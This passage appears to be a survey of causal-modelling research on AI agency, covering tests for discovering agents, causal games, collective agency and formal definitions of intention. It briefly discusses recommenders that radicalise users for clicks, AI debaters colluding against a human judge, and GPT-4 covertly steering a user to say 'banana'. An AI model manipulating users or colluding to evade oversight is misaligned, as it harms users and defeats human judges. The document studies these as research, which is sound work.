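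The theorem assumes that only decisions have incoming terminal edges, which directly implies that no other variable gets the decision label. This part of the theorem is therefore close to being assumed. The rest relies on agents that optimize perfectly and on an experimenter who can rewrite any rule in the environment. No trained system will meet these conditions exactly, though a simulated environment could give the experimenter nearly that much control.

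Kenton and his co-authors also list weaker conditions under which the procedure still finds a decision. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make changes that would alter the optimal policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. Under these weaker conditions, the procedure may also mislabel some variables as decisions.

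The procedure requires agents to have separate utilities, which excludes some cases that matter for safety. For example, if a person and a robot assistant share a utility, the procedure treats them as a single agent.

### Judging by behaviour alone

Dennett thought we are justified in describing a system in terms of goals when doing so is a useful way to predict its behaviour. Kenton and his co-authors say their definition can be seen as an elaboration of this idea or an alternative to it, depending on how one interprets Dennett.

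Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned Dennett's idea into a formal test. They describe a device by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by the function it optimises. They use Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behaviour, the probability that it is one or the other, and illustrate the method with an object's path through a toy grid. They give simpler goals a higher prior probability and assume that agents occasionally act at random. In effect, a system counts as an agent if a goal describes its behaviour more briefly than a list of its responses does.

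In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and his co-authors raise two objections to this method. First, describing a goal can't shorten an account that is already as short as possible. The mouse's whole policy may be "go right", and mentioning the cheese doesn't shorten that. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent because its size is perfect for stopping the water. An experiment avoids both problems, since the mouse changes its policy when the cheese moves and the rock stays the same when the pipe changes.

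Orseau and colleagues need only a record of behaviour, so their method applies to systems that a researcher can watch but not manipulate. The causal test, however, requires someone to change the system's surroundings and give it time to adapt. The two methods could also give different answers about a trained system that no longer learns. A long record of its behaviour may look strongly goal-directed, but the system won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects.

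### Thermostats and trained policies

The thermostat is a standard borderline case. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by the causal definition. But if its designers had known that the heater cools, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

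The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the policy is usually frozen and won't change if its actions start having different effects. Retraining in the altered environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't. Humans pass the test without retraining, because they will usually adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed.

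Kenton and his co-authors admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from this process. Relying on the creation process limits what a safety researcher can learn from the test. A positive result for a policy and its training together implies that training shaped the policy towards some end. It doesn't show how the finished policy will behave in a situation that training never covered, which is what people who deploy the system most need to know.

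### The choice of variables

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In an appendix, *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines which thermometer the factory builds, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. The designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on a different scale. Three modellers who include different variables from this example get different labels.

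| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If the true decision is missing from the model, its children get the decision label instead, and if the true utility is missing, its parents get the utility label. Kenton and his co-authors accept this because "the designer decided on a blueprint" and "someone decided to make this kind of thermometer" are both sensible descriptions of the same events. All three models contain an agent. Kenton has said he expects that merging or dropping variables won't remove agency from a model, though it may change the number of agents. He also said he has no results on this.

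They advise modellers to include only variables and mechanisms that they know how to measure and set. This rule is hard to follow for a variable such as a user's preferences.

### Carey's objection

Carey raised a more basic problem in a comment under the online summary of *Discovering Agents*. He wrote that the definition works well on diagrams whose variables are neatly divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms. To apply it to a physical system, however, one first has to know what counts as the system's policy, and whether anything that influences the policy counts as a representation of what the system's actions do. The effects themselves come too late to influence the action, so only a representation of them, such as a belief, can do so.

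Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He also asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle would have to be. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition clarified the concept somewhat, but mostly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

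Everitt agreed that the method relies on a division of the variables, but replied that the paper should have drawn more attention to an appendix that derives the division from a repeated game. The game is a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses a slot machine arm and receives a reward. The graph shows two rounds, each with an arm, a reward and their mechanisms. The policy in the second round depends on the arm and the reward in the first. If the first round's arm and reward are left out of the graph, the first round's payout odds point directly to the second round's policy. Merging the two policies into a single variable, and the payout odds into another, then gives an arrow from the payout odds to the policy. This arrow is terminal because the reward has no children, so the arm is a decision and the reward a utility.

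Everitt argued that reflexes and ants would be different if they had evolved in a different world, and that they inherit their agency from evolution, as a thermostat inherits it from its designers. He was interested in systems that are agentic in themselves, which he called "proper agents". A human would qualify by adapting to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't. He described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

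Everitt's reply is convincing for a system that plays the same game many times, where an observer can see the rounds and easily tell which part is the policy. It doesn't explain how to find the policy inside a brain or a large neural network. Tracing reflexes back to evolution also moves the test to a process that nobody can rerun under different conditions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which Everitt co-wrote, acknowledges that the 2022 method requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand and gives only a yes-or-no answer about agency.

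### What it would cost to run

Another reader asked how much computation the method needs. Kenton hadn't considered this in detail, but he estimated that the time grows with N², where N is the number of variables. That is roughly the number of pairs to test. For each pair, however, the pseudocode loops over every combination of values of the remaining variables, so each added variable more than doubles the total number of combinations. With 20 variables of two values each, there are 380 ordered pairs and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations for each pair, or nearly 100 million in all.

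The loop stops as soon as it finds a difference, so finding an arrow can be quick, but ruling one out requires trying every combination. Confirming that an arrow is terminal is also slow, because the response must disappear under every combination once the decision has no effects. In practice, each change to a mechanism would also require letting the system learn again until its behaviour settled. According to a footnote in the paper, faster methods exist but usually require further assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging some variables to reduce their number.

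There seems to be no published report of anyone running the algorithms on a trained system. In the paper, Kenton and his co-authors apply them by hand to small examples whose correct diagrams they already know. They write that the experiments can be done "in principle and under some assumptions". DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), is worded less cautiously and describes "a precise experimental process that can help assess whether a system contains an agent".

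The paper's abstract also changed. In 2022 it claimed an algorithm for "discovering agents from empirical data". The later version appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). It claims only to discover "the presence of agents", "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", which is a fairer description of what the theorem proves.

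Everitt wrote under the online summary of *Discovering Agents* that the main value of the work was to clarify concepts such as influence, incentive and agency, and that whether there are practical algorithms is "almost irrelevant". The recommender example supports his view, since it exposed a real ambiguity without any experiment. But researchers have tried the test only on systems they already understand, so they can't yet use it to determine whether an unfamiliar system contains an agent.

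### How an agent emerges from training

The bandit appendix turns one simple learning process into a diagram with an agent. In *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Ånestrand (2024) tried to do the same for learning processes in general. Fox had the original idea and supervised the thesis with Everitt and the Chalmers professor Olle Häggström. Ånestrand presents the task as moving from Dennett's physical description of a system to a description in terms of goals.

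Ånestrand begins with a graph that repeats at every step of training. Ordinary variables can influence mechanisms through arrows that Ånestrand calls update edges, such as the arrow from a reward to the policy it reinforces. The thesis allows an update edge only where the influence lasts through all later steps. Anything that affects behaviour at only one step is an ordinary variable.

The main example is a learner that sees a signal, chooses 0 or 1 and then may get a reward. When the signal is 0, choosing 1 earns the reward with probability r and choosing 0 earns it with probability 0.5 − r. After each round, the learner raises the probability of the choice it made by 0.05 if it got the reward, and lowers it by 0.05 if it didn't. It stops adjusting when the probability reaches 0 or 1.

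Once learning has settled, the learner should always choose 1 if r is above 0.25 and always choose 0 if r is below it. When the signal is 1, the best choices are reversed. The mechanism of the reward therefore influences the learned policy, just as the cheese odds influence the mouse's. Ånestrand ignores the chance that the learner settles on the worse choice. This chance is low for most values of r, but it can't be low near 0.25, where the two choices are almost equally good.

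Ånestrand then replaces the repeating graph with a single "temporally abstracted model" of the system after learning. The model applies only once the learned policies have stopped changing and the probabilities of the ordinary variables stay the same from one step to the next. If the system can settle in several ways, the model covers all of them. Under some conditions, one can interpret the model as a mechanised causal graph with decisions and utilities.

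According to the thesis, learning has to settle because someone who constantly changes their mind isn't consistently pursuing anything and is better modelled as part of the environment. Yet a system that never adapts isn't an agent either. People never stop learning, so the model could describe them only approximately, during periods when their habits and surroundings change slowly.

Ånestrand also asks whether a person's policy changes when they learn something, or whether they have a fixed policy for using a changing memory. The same question applies to an AI model with frozen weights that adjusts to what it reads. If the modeller counts the text as an observation, the policy stays the same, and the model is not an agent without its training. If the text instead counts as part of what determines the policy, the model may be an agent by itself.

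The thesis applies the method to the bandit problem and to an actor-critic learner, but only to work out which variables influence which. It includes no experiments and gives no way to tell whether a learning process will settle. A policy may settle without serving any goal, and the modeller then has to recognise that there is no agent. In other cases the learner pursues something that isn't among the variables, such as a relationship between two of them, and the modeller has to add a utility node for it.

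Ånestrand also found no general rule for sorting variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables. In a system with two learners, treating one learner's policy as an ordinary variable can make that learner part of the environment and leave only one agent. To find every possible agent, a researcher would have to try every way of dividing up the variables.

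## What if there are several agents, or one agent made of parts?

The incentive tests described so far apply to a single agent. When several agents share an environment, the best policy for each can depend on the policies of the others. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to this case in 2003 by giving each agent its own decisions and utilities. The arrows in these diagrams, as in ordinary influence diagrams, only had to represent the probabilities correctly. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues required the arrows to represent causal effects and called the result a causal game. Adding noise terms makes it a structural causal game, which can also be used to answer counterfactual questions.

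### Two robots in a warehouse

One of the group's examples has two robots. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. Robot two sees which it does, then decides whether to patrol the warehouse and repair anything broken. Robot one gets 5 points for a quick order and 2 for a slow one. When it moves quickly, it breaks something a third of the time and loses 3 points. A patrol blocks robot one half the time, and robot one then gets nothing. Robot two gets 6 points if everything ends up in working order, and loses 1 for patrolling.

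| Robot one | Robot two | Robot one expects | Robot two expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Patrols | 2 | 5 |
| Quick | Doesn't patrol | 4 | 4 |
| Slow | Patrols | 1 | 5 |
| Slow | Doesn't patrol | 2 | 6 |

For example, if robot one moves quickly and there is no patrol, robot one's expected payoff is 5 − ⅓ × 3 = 4 and robot two's is ⅔ × 6 = 4. A patrol halves robot one's expected payoff to 2 and guarantees robot two 6 − 1 = 5.

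In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Suppose robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols regardless of what robot one does. Slowing down would cut robot one's utility from 2 to 1, and not patrolling would cut robot two's from 5 to 4, so this is an equilibrium.

But it relies on robot two patrolling even after a slow move, which would give robot two 5 instead of 6. Game theorists call this a non-credible threat. They exclude such threats using subgames, which are parts of a game that one can solve independently of the rest. Robot two's choice after a slow move is one subgame, and its choice after a quick move is another. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the policies form an equilibrium in every subgame, so robot two patrols only after a quick move. Robot one then gets 2 at either speed, so there is a subgame perfect equilibrium for each speed.

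A stricter test breaks the tie by assuming that robot two makes the wrong choice with a small probability ε. Robot one's expected payoff is then 2 + 2ε if it moves quickly, because a missed patrol helps it, and 2 − ε if it moves slowly, because a needless patrol gets in its way. Robot one should therefore move quickly. Game theorists call an equilibrium that survives small mistakes of this kind trembling hand perfect.

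The group had already applied subgames and equilibrium refinements to Koller and Milch's diagrams in a 2021 conference paper, which did not deal with causality. In 2023 Fox, MacDermott, Hammond and three colleagues extended the theory to players who forget what they knew or did. An equilibrium may not exist for such players if they randomise separately at each decision.

### What a game tree can't answer

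Game theorists usually draw games with several moves as trees, with a branch for every possible choice or chance event. A tree shows the order of moves and what each player knows, but it doesn't necessarily show what causes what, or how one player's policy depends on the rest of the game.

Hammond and colleagues show why this matters with a standard example from economics. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether the worker has a degree, then decides whether to offer a job. The job is worth 5 to the worker, while university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 1 by rejecting one, and loses 2 by hiring a lazy worker. The game has three kinds of Nash equilibrium.

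| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
| Half of hard workers | All graduates, and 80% of the others | 4 |
| Everybody | All graduates, and at most 60% of the others | 3.5 |

If someone forces the worker to go to university, whatever their temperament, and the firm doesn't know, the worker's expected utility could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. The low figure comes from the equilibrium in which nobody studies. The firm never meets a graduate in that equilibrium, so a policy of rejecting all graduates doesn't lower its expected utility. The worker would lose an average of 1.5 in utility by going to university and get no job.

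If the firm knows that every worker has to go to university, it hires them all, because hiring a random worker gives it ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 and rejecting one gives it −0.5. The worker's expected payoff is then 3.5. In a causal game, the secret change is an intervention on the worker's decision, while the public one is an intervention on the worker's policy, a mechanism variable to which the firm's policy can respond. If a public lottery sent half the workers to university instead, a degree would no longer be evidence of temperament. The firm would again hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff would be 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25.

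Counterfactual questions also have to take into account what the worker's actual choice reveals. Suppose the worker did not go to university. How would they have fared if they had? In the equilibrium where half of hard workers study, not studying is evidence of laziness, so the chance that the worker is hard-working falls from ½ to ⅓. The firm hires all graduates, so the worker would have expected 5 − (⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2), or about 3.33. Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer, which appears to leave out this update.

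A tree can include some interventions, but only those that depend on events earlier in the tree. Some questions have no answer because a variable may have no value on some branches. Two trees with the same probabilities can also imply different answers to a counterfactual question. Putting all the randomness at the top of the tree solves this last problem, but amounts to adding the noise terms of a structural causal game.

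A diagram can also have subgames that the equivalent tree lacks. Suppose the firm in the job market cares only about whether the worker studied. The tree still has no smaller subgame, because the firm can't tell whether it is on the branch with a hard worker or a lazy one. In the diagram, temperament no longer has an arrow to the firm's utility, so one can solve the firm's decision separately. Subgame perfection then rules out more non-credible threats, and a computer can find equilibria faster. Every subgame of a tree has a counterpart in the equivalent diagram.

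A causal game gives one answer for each equilibrium but doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, so a modeller who wants a single answer has to make further assumptions. The basic framework also assumes that all agents know the game they are playing.

Hammond and colleagues applied the framework to home insurance in Britain, where firms attract new customers with low prices and charge them more on renewal. The regulator had proposed banning this practice, hoping to help customers. In their model, there are two firms, 28% of customers never switch, and the rest pay £38 to switch. Before the ban, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers £244. After it, one firm charges everyone £288 and the other £250, which leaves the average customer about £29 worse off.

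But these new prices do not seem to be an equilibrium. If nobody switches, the cheaper firm could charge £10 more and keep all its customers. If the more expensive firm's customers switch, that firm could keep them by charging £1 less. Hammond and his co-authors call the model highly simplified, and it is more useful for showing how to pose such a question than for predicting what the ban would do.

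### The actor and the critic

A common design in reinforcement learning combines a critic, which learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, with an actor, which learns to choose the action with the highest prediction. In the simplest version, the actor's action A influences a state S, which determines the reward R. The critic's decision Q is a table of predicted rewards, one for each action. The actor's utility is the prediction for the action it takes, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when its predictions are accurate.

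In practice, an actor-critic system tries to influence the state and the reward. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out privately that a reasonable-looking diagram implies the opposite. The diagram has the critic as its only agent and treats the actor as part of the environment. The path from the critic's decision to its utility is Q → Y → W. Because neither the state nor the reward is on this path, the test for instrumental control incentives rules out any incentive to influence them. A designer who trusted this diagram would have missed behavior that needed monitoring. Christiano therefore questioned whether incentive analysis with these diagrams was reliable.

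*Discovering Agents* answered that the diagram omitted an agent. The actor adapts its policy to the critic's scores, so Algorithms 1 and 2 label its action as a decision and Y as its utility. They assign Q and W to a second agent, the critic.

The experiments behind these labels also show how the two parts are connected. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. State 1 brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and state 0 does so with probability 0.1. The critic learns scores of 0.26 and 0.66, and the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic's scores swap too, and the actor switches to action 0. But if someone freezes the critic before the swap, the actor keeps choosing action 1. The actor therefore responds to how actions influence the state, but only through the critic.

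This explained the error in the diagram, but not why the system as a whole pursues reward. The incentive test was only for single agents, so it didn't apply to the corrected diagram. Applying it to the actor and the critic separately wouldn't help, because the state is not on the path from A to Y or the path from Q to W. Kenton wrote in the online summary of *Discovering Agents* that researchers would need to develop a concept of incentives for several agents, which should capture the combined influence of the actor and the critic.

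Causal games offered a starting point. Hammond and colleagues suggested asking, for example, whether a game has any equilibrium in which a given agent has an incentive to control a variable. But this question still concerns one agent at a time, while the actor-critic system has an aim that neither of its parts has alone. *Discovering Agents* had also suggested a single-agent diagram for this system, with only the action, the state and the reward, but gave no argument for it.

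### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) made that argument in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They consider a group to be a collective agent if a simpler model, in which one rational agent pursues a goal, successfully predicts what the group does. Under this behavioural definition, a school of fish avoiding a predator could qualify without a leader or a plan. Philosophers often require more, such as shared intentions. Jørgensen and colleagues are concerned that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a group with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone.

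To make the definition precise, they use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The modeller matches each variable in the simple model with one or more variables in the detailed model, without overlaps, and may leave some detailed variables out. The modeller also needs two translations. One, called τ, converts the values of detailed variables into values of simple ones. The other, called ω, converts interventions on the detailed mechanisms into interventions on the simple ones. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

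τ(outcome of the detailed model under y) = outcome of the simple model under ω(y).

Under the abstraction, intervening on the detailed system and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising the intervention and using the simple model to predict the result. If a model has several equilibria, the two sets of outcomes must match. The abstraction is strong if every possible intervention in the simple model also has a counterpart in the detailed one.

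In the actor-critic case, the simple model keeps the action, the state and the reward, and leaves out the critic and both utilities. Let s be the probability that an action leads to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic's most accurate score for the action is

s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀,

and the actor chooses the action with the higher score. This score is also the expected reward, so a single agent that maximised reward would make the same choice for all values of s, r₀ and r₁. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the simple model is a strong abstraction. Its diagram is action → state → reward, with the reward as utility, so the ordinary test now admits an incentive to influence the state. The diagram behind Christiano's objection fails this standard. It treats the actor's rule as fixed, so it predicts the wrong action after someone swaps the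 effects of the two actions.

The proof covers a learner that acts once, with two actions, two states and a perfectly accurate critic. The simple model has no critic, so it also can't predict the effect of tampering with one. During training, a real critic makes errors, and an actor that follows those errors may pursue something other than the reward.

Two agents that share a goal don't necessarily form a single collective agent, because that also depends on how they reason. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both get a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. A single agent in charge of both choices would always choose 1 for both, so it isn't a valid summary of the pair. If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose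 1 and they do form a collective agent.

### Ruling out a collective agent

A safety researcher may want to prove that a group does not act as an agent. But any system is an agent in a trivial sense, because it can be assigned a utility that is the same whatever happens, which makes every policy optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in response to some change in the other mechanisms.

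They prove that a variable in the simple model is not a non-trivial agent if the model is a strong abstraction and two further conditions hold:

1. The detailed variables that make up the simple variable all follow fixed rules, which don't respond to changes in any other mechanism.
2. The simple model never merges different detailed values of the variable's inputs into one.

To see why, suppose someone changes any of the other mechanisms in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, the detailed model has a matching change. The parts keep their fixed rules, so they respond to each input with the same probabilities as before. The simple model keeps all inputs distinct, so the simple variable must also respond to each input as before, which means its policy hasn't changed.

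The condition on inputs is necessary for this argument. For example, a device might always switch on a lamp at a red signal and never at an orange one, while in a simple model both signals count as "warm". If someone raises the share of warm signals that are red from 50% to 90%, the lamp goes on for 90% of warm signals instead of 50%. In the simple model, the device appears to have changed its policy, although its rule is the same.

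The requirement of fixed rules limits the theorem much more. It excludes the actor-critic system, whose actor adapts to the critic, and any group of AI systems that learn from one another. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the groups that would be most worrying. A group of systems with fixed rules could still be harmful, since the theorem shows only that the group won't adapt as an agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues present the theorem as a first example and say that the field needs a more complete theory.

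### Countries as agents

People often speak of a country as if it wanted something. To test when this is a good summary, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point, but the total harms everyone. The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen.

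The simple model treats each country as one agent whose utility has the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. In equilibrium, the country then pollutes

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q.

The experimenters lowered each citizen's a by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They computed the resulting equilibrium among the citizens and trained a neural network to translate the changes in citizens' preferences into a new ratio A/B for each country. They trained it on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicted that pollution levels would stay the same.

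They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country picks the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under the random dictator rule, the country follows the preferences of one citizen drawn at random. The table shows the average prediction errors, summed over the five countries.

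| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the simple model | Simple model compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is only a check on the method, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form, which makes each country an agent by construction. Median voting is more interesting because the simple model isn't guaranteed to fit. Under the random dictator rule, outcomes depend on a random draw that isn't available to the network, so the failure there may be due to this randomness as much as to the lack of a common goal.

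The good result for median voting is also weaker evidence than it seems. The network receives the changes for every citizen of all five countries and can give each country any ratio A/B. With the right ratios, the formula can produce any pollution levels. The network could therefore fit almost any voting rule with a predictable outcome, whether or not the countries behave like agents. A stricter test would let each country's ratio depend only on its own citizens, and would compare the simple model with one that has no agents. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism.

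They leave open how agents' way of reasoning affects whether the agents form a group, which matters for AI systems that may deal with copies of themselves or read one another's parameters. They also leave open how to infer a group's goal from its behaviour. They give no general standard for how accurate a summary has to be, which they think depends on the context. Their models describe agents that have reached an equilibrium, so they don't cover agents that are still learning, whose strategies may cycle and never settle.

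In an appendix, Jørgensen and his co-authors suggest applying the framework to AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. The method fails if the debaters collude, which would make them a collective agent with its own goal. The researchers ran no experiments on debaters or other language models.

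## How did the group define intention and deception?

An instrumental control incentive shows that an optimal agent could gain or lose by influencing a variable, but not why a particular agent acted as it did. A recommender might radicalise its users because radical users click more, or it might rank posts badly and show users extreme ones by accident. The diagram and the incentive are the same in both cases. One can't say that the system manipulated or lied to anyone without knowing whether it acted in order to produce the effect.

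### Would the agent have done the same anyway?

The group built on a definition from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner. Under this definition, an agent intends an effect if it would have had no reason to act had the effect been bound to happen anyway.

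In their main example, Louis stands to inherit money if his cousin Rufus dies. He plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, going to jail is worth −200, and he doesn't care about Sibella. If the bomb is sure to kill both and Louis has a 10% chance of going to jail, planting it has an expected value of 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80, and not planting it has a value of 0.

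If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would get 100 without the bomb, so he would leave it at home. He therefore intends to kill Rufus. If Sibella were about to die anyway, Louis would get nothing without the bomb, so he would still plant it. Her death is a side effect, even though he foresees it.

The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. Suppose each death is worth 50 to Louis. Planting the bomb still yields 80, but removing either reason alone would no longer make him give up the plan.

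| What would happen anyway | No bomb, only Rufus's death counts | No bomb, both deaths count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus dies | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella dies | 0 | 50 |
| Both die | 100 | 100 |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a set of variables Y such that, for some alternative action a′,

E[U if the agent does a] ≤ E[U if it does a′ but Y takes the values a would have given it].

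Y must be the smallest set with this property, and the agent then intends to affect every variable in it. When both deaths count, Y contains both. When only Rufus's death counts, that death is enough by itself, so Y excludes Sibella's.

The result can depend on the alternatives considered. In another of their examples, a philanthropist can fund 5 schools and 4 clinics, fund 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 to run, so he chooses the first, which yields 8. He would switch to the second programme and get 9 if the 5 schools were certain anyway, but he would not switch if the 4 clinics were certain. He therefore seems to intend only the schools. If his choice is compared only with doing nothing, he intends both, which is the natural answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the set of alternatives to the modeller and suggest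 including a default action or the action that society considers moral.

### From variables to outcomes

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends to bring about an outcome only if it is the best one the agent considers possible.

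Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found that this addition gives the wrong result when luck plays a part. In their example, a recommender earns utility when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the most utility, but the recommender can't cause this. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only by falling asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. It does not intend the watching that it causes with addictive videos.

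Ward and colleagues solve this by defining intentions over outcomes in particular settings, where a setting is one combination of values for the model's noise terms. They use the same inequality as before, but hold the variables in Y fixed only in some settings, and they require this set of settings to be as small as possible too. In a setting where the user would fall asleep whatever the recommender showed, holding the outcome fixed changes nothing, so the definition excludes that setting.

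They also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The model has to be the agent's own because intentions depend on beliefs. In an old philosophical example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend this death, because in his own model the pedestrian was somebody else.

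The graphical criterion for intention, like that for an instrumental control incentive, is a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. If the decision doesn't influence the variable, or the variable doesn't influence utility, holding the variable fixed makes no difference. One could then drop it from Y, which contradicts the requirement that Y be as small as possible. The proof covers agents that make a single decision.

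This notion of intention excludes foreseen side effects, which the law sometimes treats as intended. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it may not want the passengers to die, but few courts would call their deaths unintended. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) set out requirements for direct intent and for oblique intent, which covers such side effects. Ward and colleagues used these requirements to check their own definition, which covers only direct intent. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) had already extended the 2018 definition to foreseen side effects.

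### When the means drop out

Ward and colleagues want intention to cover the means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee should also intend to get the beans. Under their definition it does, since it would skip that step if it already had the beans. But the definition can miss a means that works only together with the action.

In the earlier recommender example, the recommender gets 7 clicks by showing a moderate user polarising posts, which radicalise the user. If the user were going to be radicalised anyway, balanced posts would get only 3 clicks, so the recommender would still show polarising ones. By Ward and colleagues' test, it therefore intends the clicks but not the radicalisation that produces them.

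In his thesis, Carey defines a second kind of intention that covers this case. He calls the existing notion additive intent, because it adds the effect of the chosen action to the rejected one. An agent has subtractive intent to cause an effect if the chosen action would do no better than the rejected one without that effect. Polarising posts shown to a user who stayed moderate would get 4 clicks, fewer than the 5 for balanced posts, so the recommender has subtractive intent to radicalise the user. Carey proves that both kinds have the same graphical criterion. Subtractive intent seems safer for questions about manipulation, since manipulation often benefits the agent only in combination with the action that causes it.

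What counts as intended also depends on the model's variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable stands for both, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that the single variable fits someone who can't imagine the man surviving.

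### Reading intentions from behaviour

Nobody can look up the causal model that an AI system uses, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of their definition. The experimenter records what the system does, changes its surroundings to guarantee some outcome, and lets the system adapt. If it changes its policy, it intended the outcome. As in *Discovering Agents*, the experimenter tests whether the system adapts and doesn't need to know its goals.

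The two definitions agree if the system adapts optimally to every possible change and gives up an alternative only for a strictly better policy. Suppose such a system switches policies when the outcome becomes certain. Its old policy would still earn the same, because the outcome is fixed at the value that policy would have produced. The new policy must therefore do at least as well, which is the inequality in the definition. Conversely, if an alternative does better once the outcome is certain, an optimal system will switch to it, and the second assumption ensures that it also switches if the two tie.

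Ward and colleagues first applied the test to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. A full test would have to check every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible.

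They then tried the test on GPT-4. A user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 replied that they should call the emergency services and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, it had intended the user to get medical help. In another exchange, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, and stopped if the user had already mentioned bananas but continued if the user mentioned apples.

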